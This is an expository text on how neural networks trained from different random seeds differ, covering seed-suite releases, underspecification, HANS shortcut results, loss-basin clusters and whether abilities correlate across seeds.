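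Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on that paraphrase task. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points for the smaller network and 2.24 for the larger. All 1,000 runs of each size began from the same pretrained weights, so the experiment measures only the effect of the fine-tuning seed. A different pretraining run might have raised or lowered all 1,000 scores together.

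To measure both effects, researchers use a nested design, in which several fine-tunings share each pretrained network. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained BERT 25 times and fine-tuned each copy five times on each of eight language tasks. That gives 125 scores per task, but they aren't 125 independent observations. If P is the variance due to pretraining and F the variance due to fine-tuning, the variance of the overall average is

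P/25 + F/125

Suppose that pretraining has a standard deviation of 1 point and fine-tuning 2 points, so the variances P and F are 1 and 4. The average then has a standard error of 0.27 points, but a researcher who treated the scores as independent would report 0.20. The underestimate is far larger with 125 fine-tunings of a single pretrained network. The standard error would appear to be 0.18, but the network is typically about a point above or below the recipe's average, and fine-tuning it more times cannot reveal that difference.

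Nesting also affects correlations between tasks. Because a researcher fine-tunes separately for each task, the random variation from fine-tuning is independent across tasks, and only the pretrained network can make scores on two tasks rise and fall together. With the invented variances above and one fine-tuning run per task, the observed correlation would be P/(P + F), or a fifth, of the correlation due to pretraining. Averaging five runs per task replaces F with F/5 and raises the fraction to 0.56. A study that skips the averaging could easily miss a real general factor across pretraining seeds.

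Newer models answer questions from a prompt without any fine-tuning for the task, so their pretrained versions don't have this problem. Post-training brings it back, because several chat models can share one pretrained network.

### The released suites

Sellam and colleagues released all 25 of their BERT models, which they trained with different seeds. The seed changes the starting weights and the order of the training data. Each model has 12 layers and was trained on books and Wikipedia for two million steps, which took about 4.5 days on 16 of Google's chips. For five of the runs, they also released 28 checkpoints each from earlier in training, 140 in total.

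The original BERT falls within the range of these copies on most tasks, but it beats all 25 at recognising duplicate questions and does worse than they do at answering questions about a passage. Sellam and colleagues couldn't reproduce the original exactly, partly because its training data are not available, so they can't say how much of these differences is due to chance.

The MultiBERTs models are all one size and are trained to fill in blanks in text. Most current language models predict the next token instead, and other suites cover that type. In 2021, Karamcheti and colleagues released ten training runs of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in a project called Mistral, which is unrelated to the French company of that name. Van der Wal and colleagues report that these runs cover two model sizes and have 600 checkpoints each.

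PolyPythias extends Pythia, a family of open models that already had one run per size. Van der Wal and colleagues added nine new seeds at each of five sizes, which makes ten per size and 50 runs in total. Every run uses the same collection of about 300 billion tokens, and a new seed changes both the starting weights and the batches. There are 154 checkpoints per run:

- one before training begins
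- ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512
- one after every thousand steps up to 143,000

The release includes the shuffled data for each seed, so researchers can look up which data a network had been trained on by any checkpoint. It also includes two runs at the largest size whose training loss spiked and whose final accuracy was unusual. Without them, the recipe would look more stable than it is.

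The PolyPythias models are weak by current standards. Models of every size scored no better than guessing on four of the eight multiple-choice tests that van der Wal and colleagues used to measure accuracy. Correlations on those tests would mostly reflect noise, so a factor analysis of them needs easier tests or finer measures, such as the probability that a model assigns to the right answer.

The suite still makes some studies easier to run. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) uses nine seeds of the smallest model at all 154 checkpoints, or 1,386 networks. The study tests whether the parts that help distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words appear at the same point in training and in the same place in the network in each run.

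In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) varied the data as well as the seed. They trained models on 25 data recipes, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion weights, with three seeds for each combination. The recipes include several public web collections, mixtures of them, and versions without code or Reddit posts. The seed changes the starting weights and the data order.

The 1,050 models come from 400 complete training runs and 650 partial ones. Only the models with 1 billion weights have three complete runs. At the other 13 sizes, the second and third runs stop after 25% of the planned compute, though researchers can still compare the three seeds up to that point.

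Three seeds are far too few to estimate a correlation for one recipe. But subtracting each recipe's average and pooling the runs at the largest size gives 50 independent deviations (two from each of 25 recipes), compared with nine from the ten seeds of one PolyPythias size. The pooled correlation is an average over recipes. DataDecide is also the only one of these suites that lets researchers compare differences between recipes with differences between seeds.

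| Suite | Seeds | Sizes | Data recipes | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | 25 | 1 | 1 | 28 extra for each of five runs |
| GPT-2 runs | 10 runs in total | 124M and 355M | 1 | 600 per run |
| PolyPythias | 10 per size | 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M, 410M | 1 | 154 per run |
| DataDecide | 3 per recipe and size | 14, from 4M to 1B | 25 | Over 30,000 in total |

These models are all much smaller than modern commercial systems, and results from them may overstate how much seeds matter at that size. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of larger models trained from different seeds became more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never did.

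Sets of larger models exist, but they are less useful for this purpose. Madaan and colleagues trained ten copies of a 7-billion-weight model on 210 billion tokens, with 21 checkpoints, but van der Wal and colleagues reported in 2025 that the models weren't public. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) includes runs at 3 billion weights with three seeds for each training method. The second and third seeds were added to check that the paper's main comparison didn't depend on one run, and three seeds are too few for a correlation matrix.

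### From a set of runs to a claim about a procedure

Sellam and colleagues distinguish an artifact, which is one trained network, from the procedure that produced it. The procedure includes the network's design, its data, how its starting weights are drawn and the quantity that training minimises. Someone who downloads a single model can test the artifact, but claims such as "this kind of training makes models less biased" are about the procedure. Models trained with different seeds are a sample of the networks that the procedure can produce. The sample covers only that procedure, so the 25 copies of BERT provide no evidence about what would happen with different data.

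The Multi-Bootstrap is Sellam and colleagues' method for attaching uncertainty to such claims. It starts from a table with a row for every test question, a column for every seed and a score in each cell. The method then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw as many columns as the table has, at random and with replacement, so that some seeds appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw the rows in the same way.
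3. Calculate the average score in the resulting table.
4. Repeat this many times, for example 1,000.

The spread of the averages estimates how much the result would change with new seeds and new questions. If each pretrained network has several fine-tunings, the researcher averages over them first so that they don't count as extra seeds.

When comparing two procedures, the method draws seeds according to whether the networks are paired. If an intervention starts from existing networks, each altered network is paired with its original, and the method draws the same seeds for both so that any luck they share cancels out. If the two procedures have separate runs, the method draws their seeds independently. When one side is a single published model, the researcher can only check where its score falls in the other side's range, because one model gives no information about how much its own procedure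 varies.

Sellam and colleagues applied this to gender bias. Their test has 720 sentences about 60 occupations, and the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. They measured bias as the correlation between how strongly the model links an occupation with one gender and the actual share of men and women in that occupation. Accuracy hardly varied between pretraining seeds, but the bias measure ran from about 0.1 to 0.7, so a study of a single copy of BERT could have found either weak or strong bias.

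They then continued training each of the 25 networks on text with swapped pronouns, which lowered the average bias from 0.42 to 0.26. The paired method gave a p-value of 0.001 (the share of redrawn tables in which the bias did not fall). They also trained 25 new networks on such text from the beginning, and these had a lower average bias of 0.19. The p-value for this further reduction depends on what the method redraws.

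| What the method redraws | p-value |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

A researcher who accounted only for variation between seeds would have reported a clear improvement. The variance of the estimate is roughly the sum of a part that shrinks with more seeds and a part that shrinks with more test questions. With only 60 occupations, even hundreds of runs would have left the p-value near 0.05.

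Having few seeds limits a comparison just as severely. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares two training methods with three seeds each, and every run of the new method beat every run of the old one. If the methods were equally good, this would still happen by chance one time in 20. Without further assumptions, a comparison of three runs with three therefore can't give a one-sided p-value below 0.05, however large the gap.

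Sellam and colleagues prove that the Multi-Bootstrap works for scores that are averages over test questions. They expect it to work for some other measures, but a correlation between two abilities across seeds is harder to handle because redrawing the questions adds test noise to every seed's scores, which weakens the correlation in each redrawn table. A confidence interval for a factor loading would need to correct for this.

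## How differently identically trained networks generalize

Networks that differ only in their seed usually score almost the same on test data from the same source as the training data (in-distribution data), but their scores can differ widely on data that come from a different source or follow a different pattern (out-of-distribution data). The amount of variation a study of seeds can analyse therefore depends largely on its choice of tests.

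### One hundred fine-tunings of BERT

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. The network decides whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second (entailment), contradicts it or does neither. Every run began from the same pretrained weights, and only the fine-tuning seed differed.

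All 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on 9,815 held-out MNLI pairs. On average, two networks gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. All 100 were right on 6,526 pairs and all 100 were wrong on 526, which together make up 72% of the set.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the same networks on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that expose three shortcuts a network might learn from MNLI.

- Lexical overlap: assume that a sentence implies anything made from its own words. "The doctor was paid by the actor" would then imply "The doctor paid the actor".
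- Subsequence: assume that a sentence implies any unbroken string of words within it. "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced".
- Constituent: assume that a sentence implies any complete phrase in its grammatical structure. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept".

For each of the three shortcuts, HANS has pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer and pairs where it gives the wrong one, which makes six categories. It has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing would score 50%.

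| HANS category | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, shortcut right | 93% | 96% | 98% | 1 |
| Subsequence, shortcut right | 98% | 99% | 100% | 0 |
| Constituent, shortcut right | 96% | 99% | 100% | 1 |
| Lexical overlap, shortcut wrong | 5% | 28% | 55% | 12 |
| Subsequence, shortcut wrong | 1% | 5% | 14% | 2 |
| Constituent, shortcut wrong | 3% | 13% | 24% | 4 |

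The widest differences are in the fourth row. One kind of pair in that category swaps subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". A person needs only basic grammar to judge these pairs, but the networks' accuracy on them ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points.

The other five categories look stable partly because their averages are close to 0% or 100%, where there is little room to vary. Averaging also hides some variation. The last row combines five kinds of sentence, and accuracy on one of them ranged from 14% to 70%. An example of that kind is "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor", which does not imply "The senators ran". The networks mostly failed on the other kinds, which lowered the category's average and narrowed its range.

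We can check whether such spreads are larger than chance would produce. The independent-errors model assumes that, across seeds, whether a network gets one test item right is independent of whether it gets another right. On 1,000 items, the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds would then be at most 1.6 points, the value for coin flips (0.5/√1000). The standard deviation on subject-object swaps is 17 points, so the networks must differ in something that affects many sentences at once, such as how strongly each follows the shortcut.

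The MNLI scores are much closer to what independent errors would produce. If a run gets an item right with probability p, two runs differ on it with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the item's variance. The networks disagreed on 6.9% of the labels, so independent errors across the 9,815 items would produce a standard deviation of at most √(0.069/2/9,815), or 0.19 points. The range of 1.2 points across 100 runs suggests an actual standard deviation of about 0.24, so most of the variation on MNLI could be noise.

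McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end at many different sets of weights that fit MNLI equally well, so small random differences decide which one a run reaches. In earlier work they cite, 50 networks trained on an artificial task all scored above 99% on familiar data, but between nearly 0% and over 90% on one unfamiliar test. The designers of such experiments deliberately left certain examples out of the training data. MNLI is ordinary text without deliberate gaps, but networks trained on it still varied in how they generalized.

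### Many solutions with the same score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different networks that score about equally well on in-distribution data. The training data and validation score then don't determine which of these networks a run produces.

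A small invented network shows how this can happen. Its output for a sentence pair is a weighted sum of two cues, word overlap and grammar. In every training pair, both cues equal the correct output, so any two weights that sum to 1 fit the training data perfectly. Because the cues are identical, training always changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them keeps its random initial value.

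| | Starting weights (overlap, grammar) | Final weights | Output when overlap is 1 and grammar is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 0.3, −0.1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Seed 2 | −0.2, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.3 |

The two seeds give identical answers on any in-distribution test. If an output above 0.5 means entailment, they give opposite answers to a pair of sentences with the same words but different meanings. In real data, the cues disagree in some training examples. Those examples favor one cue, but they may have too little effect on training to determine which one a network learns.

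D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict between the training data and the intended use. They cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink because doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink improves predictions on the training data, so we'd expect every run to learn to rely on it. When a task is underspecified, runs fail in different ways, and some may not fail at all.

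To look for such differences, they trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger classifier pretrained on far more images, 30 times, starting each run from the same pretrained copy. They tested both sets of networks on distorted copies of the ImageNet test photographs and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

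| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Across training runs, ResNet-50's scores varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. BiT was far more accurate on every distorted set, but its most variable score still had a standard deviation of 1.9 points. BiT's runs shared one pretrained network, so they may understate how much separately pretrained copies would differ. The distortions were at their most severe setting, and milder ones may produce smaller differences.

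ObjectNet is a useful case because scores vary little between runs, but the variation is probably real. D'Amour and colleagues compared the spread in scores with the spread expected if errors fell at random among the runs, which is close to the independent-errors model. On ordinary ImageNet, the spread was consistent with chance (p = 0.20 for ResNet-50 and 0.47 for BiT). On ObjectNet, it was larger than chance would explain (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50 and lower still for BiT).

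The medical results follow the same pattern, though the evidence is weaker for skin conditions. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks to detect eye disease caused by diabetes and tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The networks' ability to rank patients by risk varied more on these photographs than on the standard test, and the smaller number of photographs (287 against 3,712) did not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Ten classifiers of skin conditions also seemed to vary more on some skin types than on others. But only one of the four skin types they checked gave a p-value below 0.05 (p = 0.03), and at least one of four checks would give a p-value that low by chance about 11% of the time.

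For language, they pretrained a larger version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times on MNLI. All 100 networks scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard MNLI test, but their HANS scores again varied widely. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.07 (95% interval −0.14 to 0.27), so a developer who kept the run with the best MNLI score would learn almost nothing about its HANS score.

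This design also bears on McCoy and colleagues' conjecture that networks would vary even more if their pretraining differed too. D'Amour and colleagues compared the variation between pretrained networks with the variation among fine-tunings of the same one, and report an F statistic of 4.95 for HANS. If they calculated it in the usual way, the variance due to pretraining is about (4.95 − 1)/20, or 0.2 times the variance due to fine-tuning. Pretraining then accounts for about a sixth of the total variance, and varying it raises the standard deviation by only about 9%. With just five pretrained networks, the estimate is very rough, and a share of 3% or two thirds would also fit the data.

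Underspecification also affects social bias. When D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned the same five networks to work out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%. Gender bias varied much more, as it had in Sellam and colleagues' copies of BERT. It ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 on the kind of measure Sellam and colleagues used, and from 0.3 to 0.7 on a sentence-similarity task.

### Clusters of solutions

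If different seeds lead to different solutions, those solutions could form a continuum or fall into a few distinct types. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) looked for types among the same 100 networks that McCoy and colleagues had trained on MNLI.

Their method uses the loss surface, which treats the loss as a height above every possible setting of the weights. They take two trained networks, A and B, and mix their weights in varying proportions:

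mixed weights = α × (weights of A) + (1 − α) × (weights of B)

As α goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from B to A. If the loss stays low all the way, the networks lie in the same basin, a connected low region of the loss surface. If the loss rises along the way, a barrier separates them. For example, if two networks each have a loss of 0.5 and the loss of their mixture peaks at 0.8, the barrier is 0.3. Juneja and colleagues used the largest barrier on any stretch of the line, which they call the convexity gap, because measuring only from the two ends can miss a bump in the middle.

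They measured this gap for every pair of networks, then grouped the networks with small gaps between them. This gave one group of 88 networks and another of 12.

| | Group of 88 | Group of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MNLI | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Accuracy on HANS, lexical overlap shortcut wrong | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Standard deviation on the same HANS pairs (points) | 11.0 | 3.3 |

The 12 networks in the smaller group nearly always followed the lexical overlap shortcut, but group membership explains only 29% of the variance in HANS accuracy. The difference between the group averages produces a variance of 0.12 × 0.88 × 20.5², or about 44, out of a total of about 152. Most of the remaining variance is among the other 88 networks. A continuous measure of where each network sits relative to the two groups has a correlation of 0.67 with HANS accuracy, so it explains 45% of the variance.

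The larger group did worse in one respect, because its networks were more likely to follow the constituent shortcut, which requires some knowledge of grammatical structure. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the larger group had learned to use grammar, if crudely, and that the smaller one treated sentences as unordered collections of words. Another possible explanation is that some networks are more inclined to answer "entailment". For all three shortcuts, networks that did better on the pairs where the shortcut fails did worse on the pairs where it works. A difference in this inclination would produce that pattern even if the networks handled grammar the same way.

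The clusters were less clear in other settings. Juneja and colleagues found two groups among 100 networks fine-tuned to recognise duplicate questions, but the groups' scores on pairs with scrambled word order differed by only about a point. Group membership matched ordinary validation scores more closely than out-of-distribution scores. In a grammar task, only one of 48 networks was separate from the rest, and it did better on unfamiliar sentences. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but longer pretraining, on MNLI. Those networks formed no clear clusters, although the barriers between them were about as high as between the BERT networks.

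Fine-tuning BERT in two stages, first only the new output layer and then the whole network, mostly removed the clusters. The first stage has a single best solution, so every run begins the second from nearly the same weights. Without the first stage, the runs can separate early and stay apart. In the duplicate-question task, networks near the border between the groups sometimes moved into the larger group with more training, but those near the centre of either group became more firmly part of it, so longer training alone would probably not have made all the networks alike.

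An image task produced a similar split. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, fine-tuned classifiers to decide whether two objects in a picture were identical. They trained each network on one kind of object, such as random squiggles, handwritten characters or photographs, and then tested it on the other kinds. In two of their setups, the results had two peaks across five seeds:

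- Networks of a type called CLIP ViT, trained on squiggles, nearly all reached almost 100% on the other kinds of object, but one seed in five scored much lower on all of them.
- Networks of a type called CLIP ResNet, trained on characters, mostly scored above 80% on the other kinds, but two seeds in five scored much lower.

These runs started from the same weights and differed only in the order of the training images. Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that this order can determine whether a network learns the general solution. Their main results are medians over five seeds, which don't show the low runs. Five seeds also leave the failure rate very uncertain, since one failure in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%. Tartaglini and colleagues didn't measure barriers between the networks, so we don't know whether the low runs lay in a separate basin.

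Clusters of runs can mislead a factor analysis. If a few runs form a second group that scores lower on several tests, those tests will correlate across the whole sample even if they are unrelated within each group.

### Stable averages, changing answers

The evidence so far comes from classifiers, most of them fine-tuned from one pretrained network. Pretraining runs of language models look more stable. In the PolyPythias suite, van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy was generally consistent across the ten seeds at each model size. On the four tests where every size did better than guessing, they flagged any run more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. They found only two, both at the largest size, and these were the two whose training loss had spiked.

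This rule can catch a run that has gone wrong, but it can't show that the others are close together. It compares each run with the spread of its own group, so it would find few outliers whether that spread was 0.2 points or 5. If all the runs varied normally, about five of the 200 scores (five sizes, ten seeds and four tests) would fall outside the limits by chance. The loss spikes are better evidence that the two flagged runs differed from the rest.

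The individual answers were much less consistent than the averages. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each network's answers with those of the first seed, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. It rose to about 0.7 early in training, possibly because every network began by choosing the same wrong answers, and then settled at about 0.5. On a question with four equally popular options, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two networks give the same answer 62.5% of the time. The 93.1% agreement between the BERT networks on MNLI would be a kappa of about 0.9 if the three labels were equally common.

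Networks trained from different seeds can have similar average scores but answer different questions correctly. Suppose that on 30% of a test's 1,000 questions, one network is right and the other is wrong. If those differences are independent across questions, the standard deviation of the total score across seeds is only √(0.15/1,000), or about 1.2 percentage points, because the questions that only one network gets right are roughly balanced by those that only the other gets right. A stable average is therefore weak evidence that two networks have learned the same things.

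For larger models, with 1 billion weights, Magnusson and colleagues report in DataDecide that the standard deviation across three seeds was as high as 2 percentage points for some data recipes on most tests. That is the top of the range, and a standard deviation from three runs is very imprecise. If the true value were the same for all 25 recipes, the largest of 25 such estimates would typically be about twice the true value, so we would expect a maximum of 2 points from a true standard deviation of about 1 point. Independent errors could produce most of that 1 point on a test of 1,000 questions. The same spread on a much longer test would be better evidence that the seeds differ in ability.

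### What accounts for the different results

Much of the disagreement comes from the kind of test. MNLI's held-out pairs resemble the training pairs, and HANS breaks a pattern that usually holds in them. For a language model pretrained on general text, it is harder to separate tests that match the training data from tests that don't. The closest match is the loss on held-out text, and in Kim and colleagues' runs its standard deviation was 0.2% of its value. Multiple-choice exams match less closely, because their questions resemble text in the training data but the model wasn't trained specifically to answer them. We might expect seeds to vary more on such exams than on the loss and less than on tests like HANS, and these studies found roughly that.

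The measured variation between runs also depends on the metric. Accuracy records only whether the model ranked the right option first, so a tiny change in probability can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Magnusson and colleagues report that metrics based on probabilities can reduce the variation between runs relative to the differences between data recipes. This helps developers choose a recipe. Whether it helps a study of seeds depends on whether these metrics remove only noise or also real differences between the runs.

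Model size doesn't explain in any simple way how much identically trained networks differ. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models became more alike late in training, and the longer-trained RoBERTa had no clear clusters. But in Jordan's experiments, the larger BERT varied more after fine-tuning than the smaller one, and BiT's accuracy on altered contrast varied more than ResNet-50's. The ResNet-50 runs averaged only 9% on that test, so they had less room to vary and could look stable just because they consistently failed.

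Some differences remain unexplained. Van der Wal and colleagues also found large variation between seeds on measures of gender bias, but attributed it to small or badly written tests rather than to real differences between the networks. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks from the same pretraining run tended to have similar gender associations in the pronoun task, which unreliable tests alone wouldn't produce. The two studies used different models and tests, so both may be right. PolyPythias and DataDecide also didn't include a test like HANS, whose questions separate one shortcut from another, so stable scores across seeds on ordinary benchmarks don't rule out hidden differences in strategy.

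A study of how abilities vary together needs tests on which seeds really differ, because differences due to noise can't correlate with scores on another test. We can estimate the share of noise by comparing the variance that independent errors would produce with the variance across runs. On MNLI, independent errors would produce a standard deviation of at most 0.19 points, and the standard deviation across runs is about 0.24, so noise could account for nearly two thirds of the variance. On subject-object swaps, noise could account for less than 1% of the variance if there are 1,000 test sentences.

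## Do abilities rise and fall together across seeds?

The simplest case is a set of seeds that don't differ in ability at all, so that their scores vary only by noise.

### If every error is independent

Under the independent-errors model, accuracy on n questions is the average of n separate coin flips. Each question has its own probability p that a run will answer it correctly, which gives:

variance of accuracy = Σ p(1 − p) / n²

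Questions that every network gets right, or every network gets wrong, add nothing to the sum. Suppose that on a 1,000-question test all networks answer the same 700 questions correctly and the same 100 incorrectly, and p is 0.5 for the other 200. The variance is 200 × 0.25 / 1,000², or 0.00005, which gives a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. Although no seed is better than any other, the highest-scoring of 20 seeds would typically score about 1.3 points above the 80% average.

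The covariance between two tests is the average covariance over all pairs of questions, one from each test. If the model also holds between tests, all of these covariances are zero, so the correlation matrix across seeds is zero off the diagonal and there is no factor. A small sample can still appear to show one by chance. With ten seeds and four unrelated tests, the sample correlations would have a standard deviation of 0.33, and the first principal component would typically capture about 45% of the variance instead of the true 25%.

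Jordan tested whether networks recognise different CIFAR-10 images independently by training 60,000 classifiers that differed only in their seed. Under independence, accuracy after 64 epochs would have a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the actual value was 0.149. For example, 36.2% of the networks recognised one image and 60.7% recognised another. If the two were independent, 21.97% would recognise both, and 21.83% did. Among about 50 million pairs of images, only five differed from the prediction by more than two points.

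Jordan also split the 10,000 test images into halves. Networks that scored in the top quarter on one half averaged only 0.02 points above the mean on the other. Two halves of one test are about as similar as two tests can be, so tests of different abilities would be unlikely to correlate across these seeds.

The independent-errors model failed for short training runs. For networks trained for four epochs, it predicted a standard deviation of 0.22 points, but the actual value was 0.56, and networks that did well on one half usually did well on the other. Errors are therefore independent under some training procedures but not all.

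### How much of the spread is real

Jordan gives a formula for separating real differences from noise:

real variance = n/(n − 1) × (observed variance − Σ p(1 − p) / n²)

The real variance is the variance in accuracy that would remain if the test had unlimited similar questions. Dividing it by the observed variance gives the test's reliability across seeds. The last column of this table is calculated from Jordan's figures.

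| Networks and test | Observed standard deviation (points) | Real standard deviation (points) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.52 | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.149 | 0.033 | 5% |
| ImageNet classifiers | 0.118 | 0.034 | 8% |
| Smaller BERT, paraphrase task | 0.80 | 0.21 | 7% |
| Larger BERT, paraphrase task | 2.24 | 2.08 | 86% |

Noise weakens correlations, and reliability lets a researcher estimate by how much:

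real correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

If two tests have reliabilities of 30% and 50%, an observed correlation of 0.2 implies a correlation of 0.52 between the underlying abilities. If both tests had a reliability of 5%, their scores would have a correlation of only 0.05 even if the underlying abilities were perfectly correlated.

Adding questions makes a test more reliable because it reduces noise without shrinking the real differences between seeds. At 64 epochs, though, CIFAR-10 would need about 190,000 test images to reach a reliability of 50%. It is easier to choose a test on which seeds really differ. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measures how often a classifier provably keeps its answer when an image changes slightly. Across seeds, the results on two test sets of handwritten digits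 correlated at 0.966 or higher at every size of change tested. On another image collection, Mars Frost, the correlation fell as low as 0.311, so high reliability on one data set doesn't guarantee it on another.

The formula needs an estimate of p for each question, which is rough with only a few runs. Jordan proves a shortcut for questions with two possible answers. If networks are calibrated, meaning that of the images that 30% of runs label "cat", 30% are cats, the variance due to noise is about the error rate divided by twice the number of questions. An error rate of 10% on 1,000 questions gives a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The shortcut explained 99.6% of the variation across 511 tasks made from CIFAR-10, but language models may not be calibrated in this way on exam questions.

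### How little dependence a factor needs

If answers to different questions are related across seeds, the variance of accuracy has a second part:

variance of accuracy = (Σ p(1 − p) + sum of the covariances between different questions) / n²

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, calculated both parts for networks fine-tuned from different seeds. The first part was similar on standard tests and on tests that probe for particular weaknesses, such as HANS, meaning that results on individual questions were about equally unpredictable on both. The second part was much larger on the probing tests, where networks that got one question right tended to get others right too.

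Very weak links between questions are enough to matter. In the 1,000-question example, suppose that every pair of the 200 uncertain questions correlates at 0.01 across seeds. The variance triples, and the standard deviation rises from 0.7 to 1.2 points. If a second test has the same structure, and its uncertain questions correlate at 0.01 with those on the first, the two scores correlate at

200 × 0.01 / (1 + 199 × 0.01) = 0.67

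Averaging over many questions cancels the independent variation and leaves the shared variation. A strong general factor across seeds could therefore come from correlations between individual questions that are too weak to notice. In Jordan's long trainings, the average correlation between two images was only about 0.000005.

The correlations on HANS are far stronger. McCoy and colleagues found a mean accuracy of 19% on the subject-object swaps, with a standard deviation of 17 points across seeds. This implies an average correlation between two sentences of at least 0.19 or so. The whole set of swaps is therefore about as informative as five independent questions, however many sentences it contains.

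McCoy and colleagues' figures also show how closely accuracy on different kinds of sentence moved together. The category where accuracy varied most has five kinds, including swaps. Across the 100 runs, the standard deviation of accuracy was 17 points for swaps, 18 for prepositional phrases, 14 for relative clauses, 15 for conjunctions and 1 for passives. If the five varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of 6.4 points, and if they were perfectly correlated it would be 13. The actual value was 12, which implies an average correlation of about 0.8 (0.7 to 0.9, allowing for rounding). This assumes that each kind has the same number of sentences, which fits the reported averages.

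These scores rise and fall together across seeds as strongly as benchmarks do across models. But the factor they share isn't general, because Juneja and colleagues found that the same runs tended to do worse on the pairs where the shortcut works. A factor that raises some scores and lowers others is better described as a strategy, such as readily answering "entailment", than as an ability.

### A thousand classifiers on five tests

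No published factor analysis or principal component analysis of seeds appears to exist, though a search could have missed one. The available analyses, such as *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, use different models as their cases. The closest substitute is a set of pairwise correlations that Jordan calculated for 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet from different seeds. Each network took five tests:

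- the ordinary ImageNet test
- ImageNet-V2, a second test set that its makers built to match the first
- ObjectNet, with its familiar objects in unusual settings
- ImageNet-Sketch, made up of drawings
- ImageNet-R, which also contains many sketch-like images

Of the ten pairs among the five tests, the most strongly correlated was ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, at 0.37. The other nine correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1. The first principal component can therefore capture at most about 31% of the variance, compared with 20% if the tests were uncorrelated. Across language models, researchers have found that the first component captures 64% to 92%.

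Some of the weak correlations are uninformative. Real differences between seeds account for only about 8% of the variance on ordinary ImageNet and probably about 7% on ImageNet-V2, so even a perfect correlation between those differences would appear as about 0.08. The correlation of about 0.03 between ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet is better evidence, because real differences between seeds are larger on both tests. Even if they accounted for only a quarter of the variance on each, the correlation corrected for noise would be about 0.13.

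Jordan suggests that scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch correlate because both contain sketch-like images, which differ from the training photographs. If so, some seeds produce networks that are better at recognizing drawings but not unusual photographs. All five tests require naming objects in pictures, so we might expect a general factor to appear here if seeds produced one. But the networks are all small image classifiers with the same design, so the result may not hold for language models.

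### Factors that come from failed runs

Failed runs can produce a strong factor just as clusters of runs can. Suppose that 20% of training runs go wrong, and that a failed run scores 4 standard deviations lower than a normal one on each of two tasks. Among normal runs, the tasks are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The gap between the groups adds a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 × 4², or 2.56, to each task and the same amount to their covariance. The expected correlation is therefore

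2.56 / (1 + 2.56) = 0.72

With ten such tasks, every pair would correlate at 0.72, and the first principal component would capture about 75% of the variance. Haznitrama and colleagues found a factor about that strong across 156 commercial and open models. Using ranks instead of scores only reduces the problem, because the rank correlation would still be nearly 0.5.

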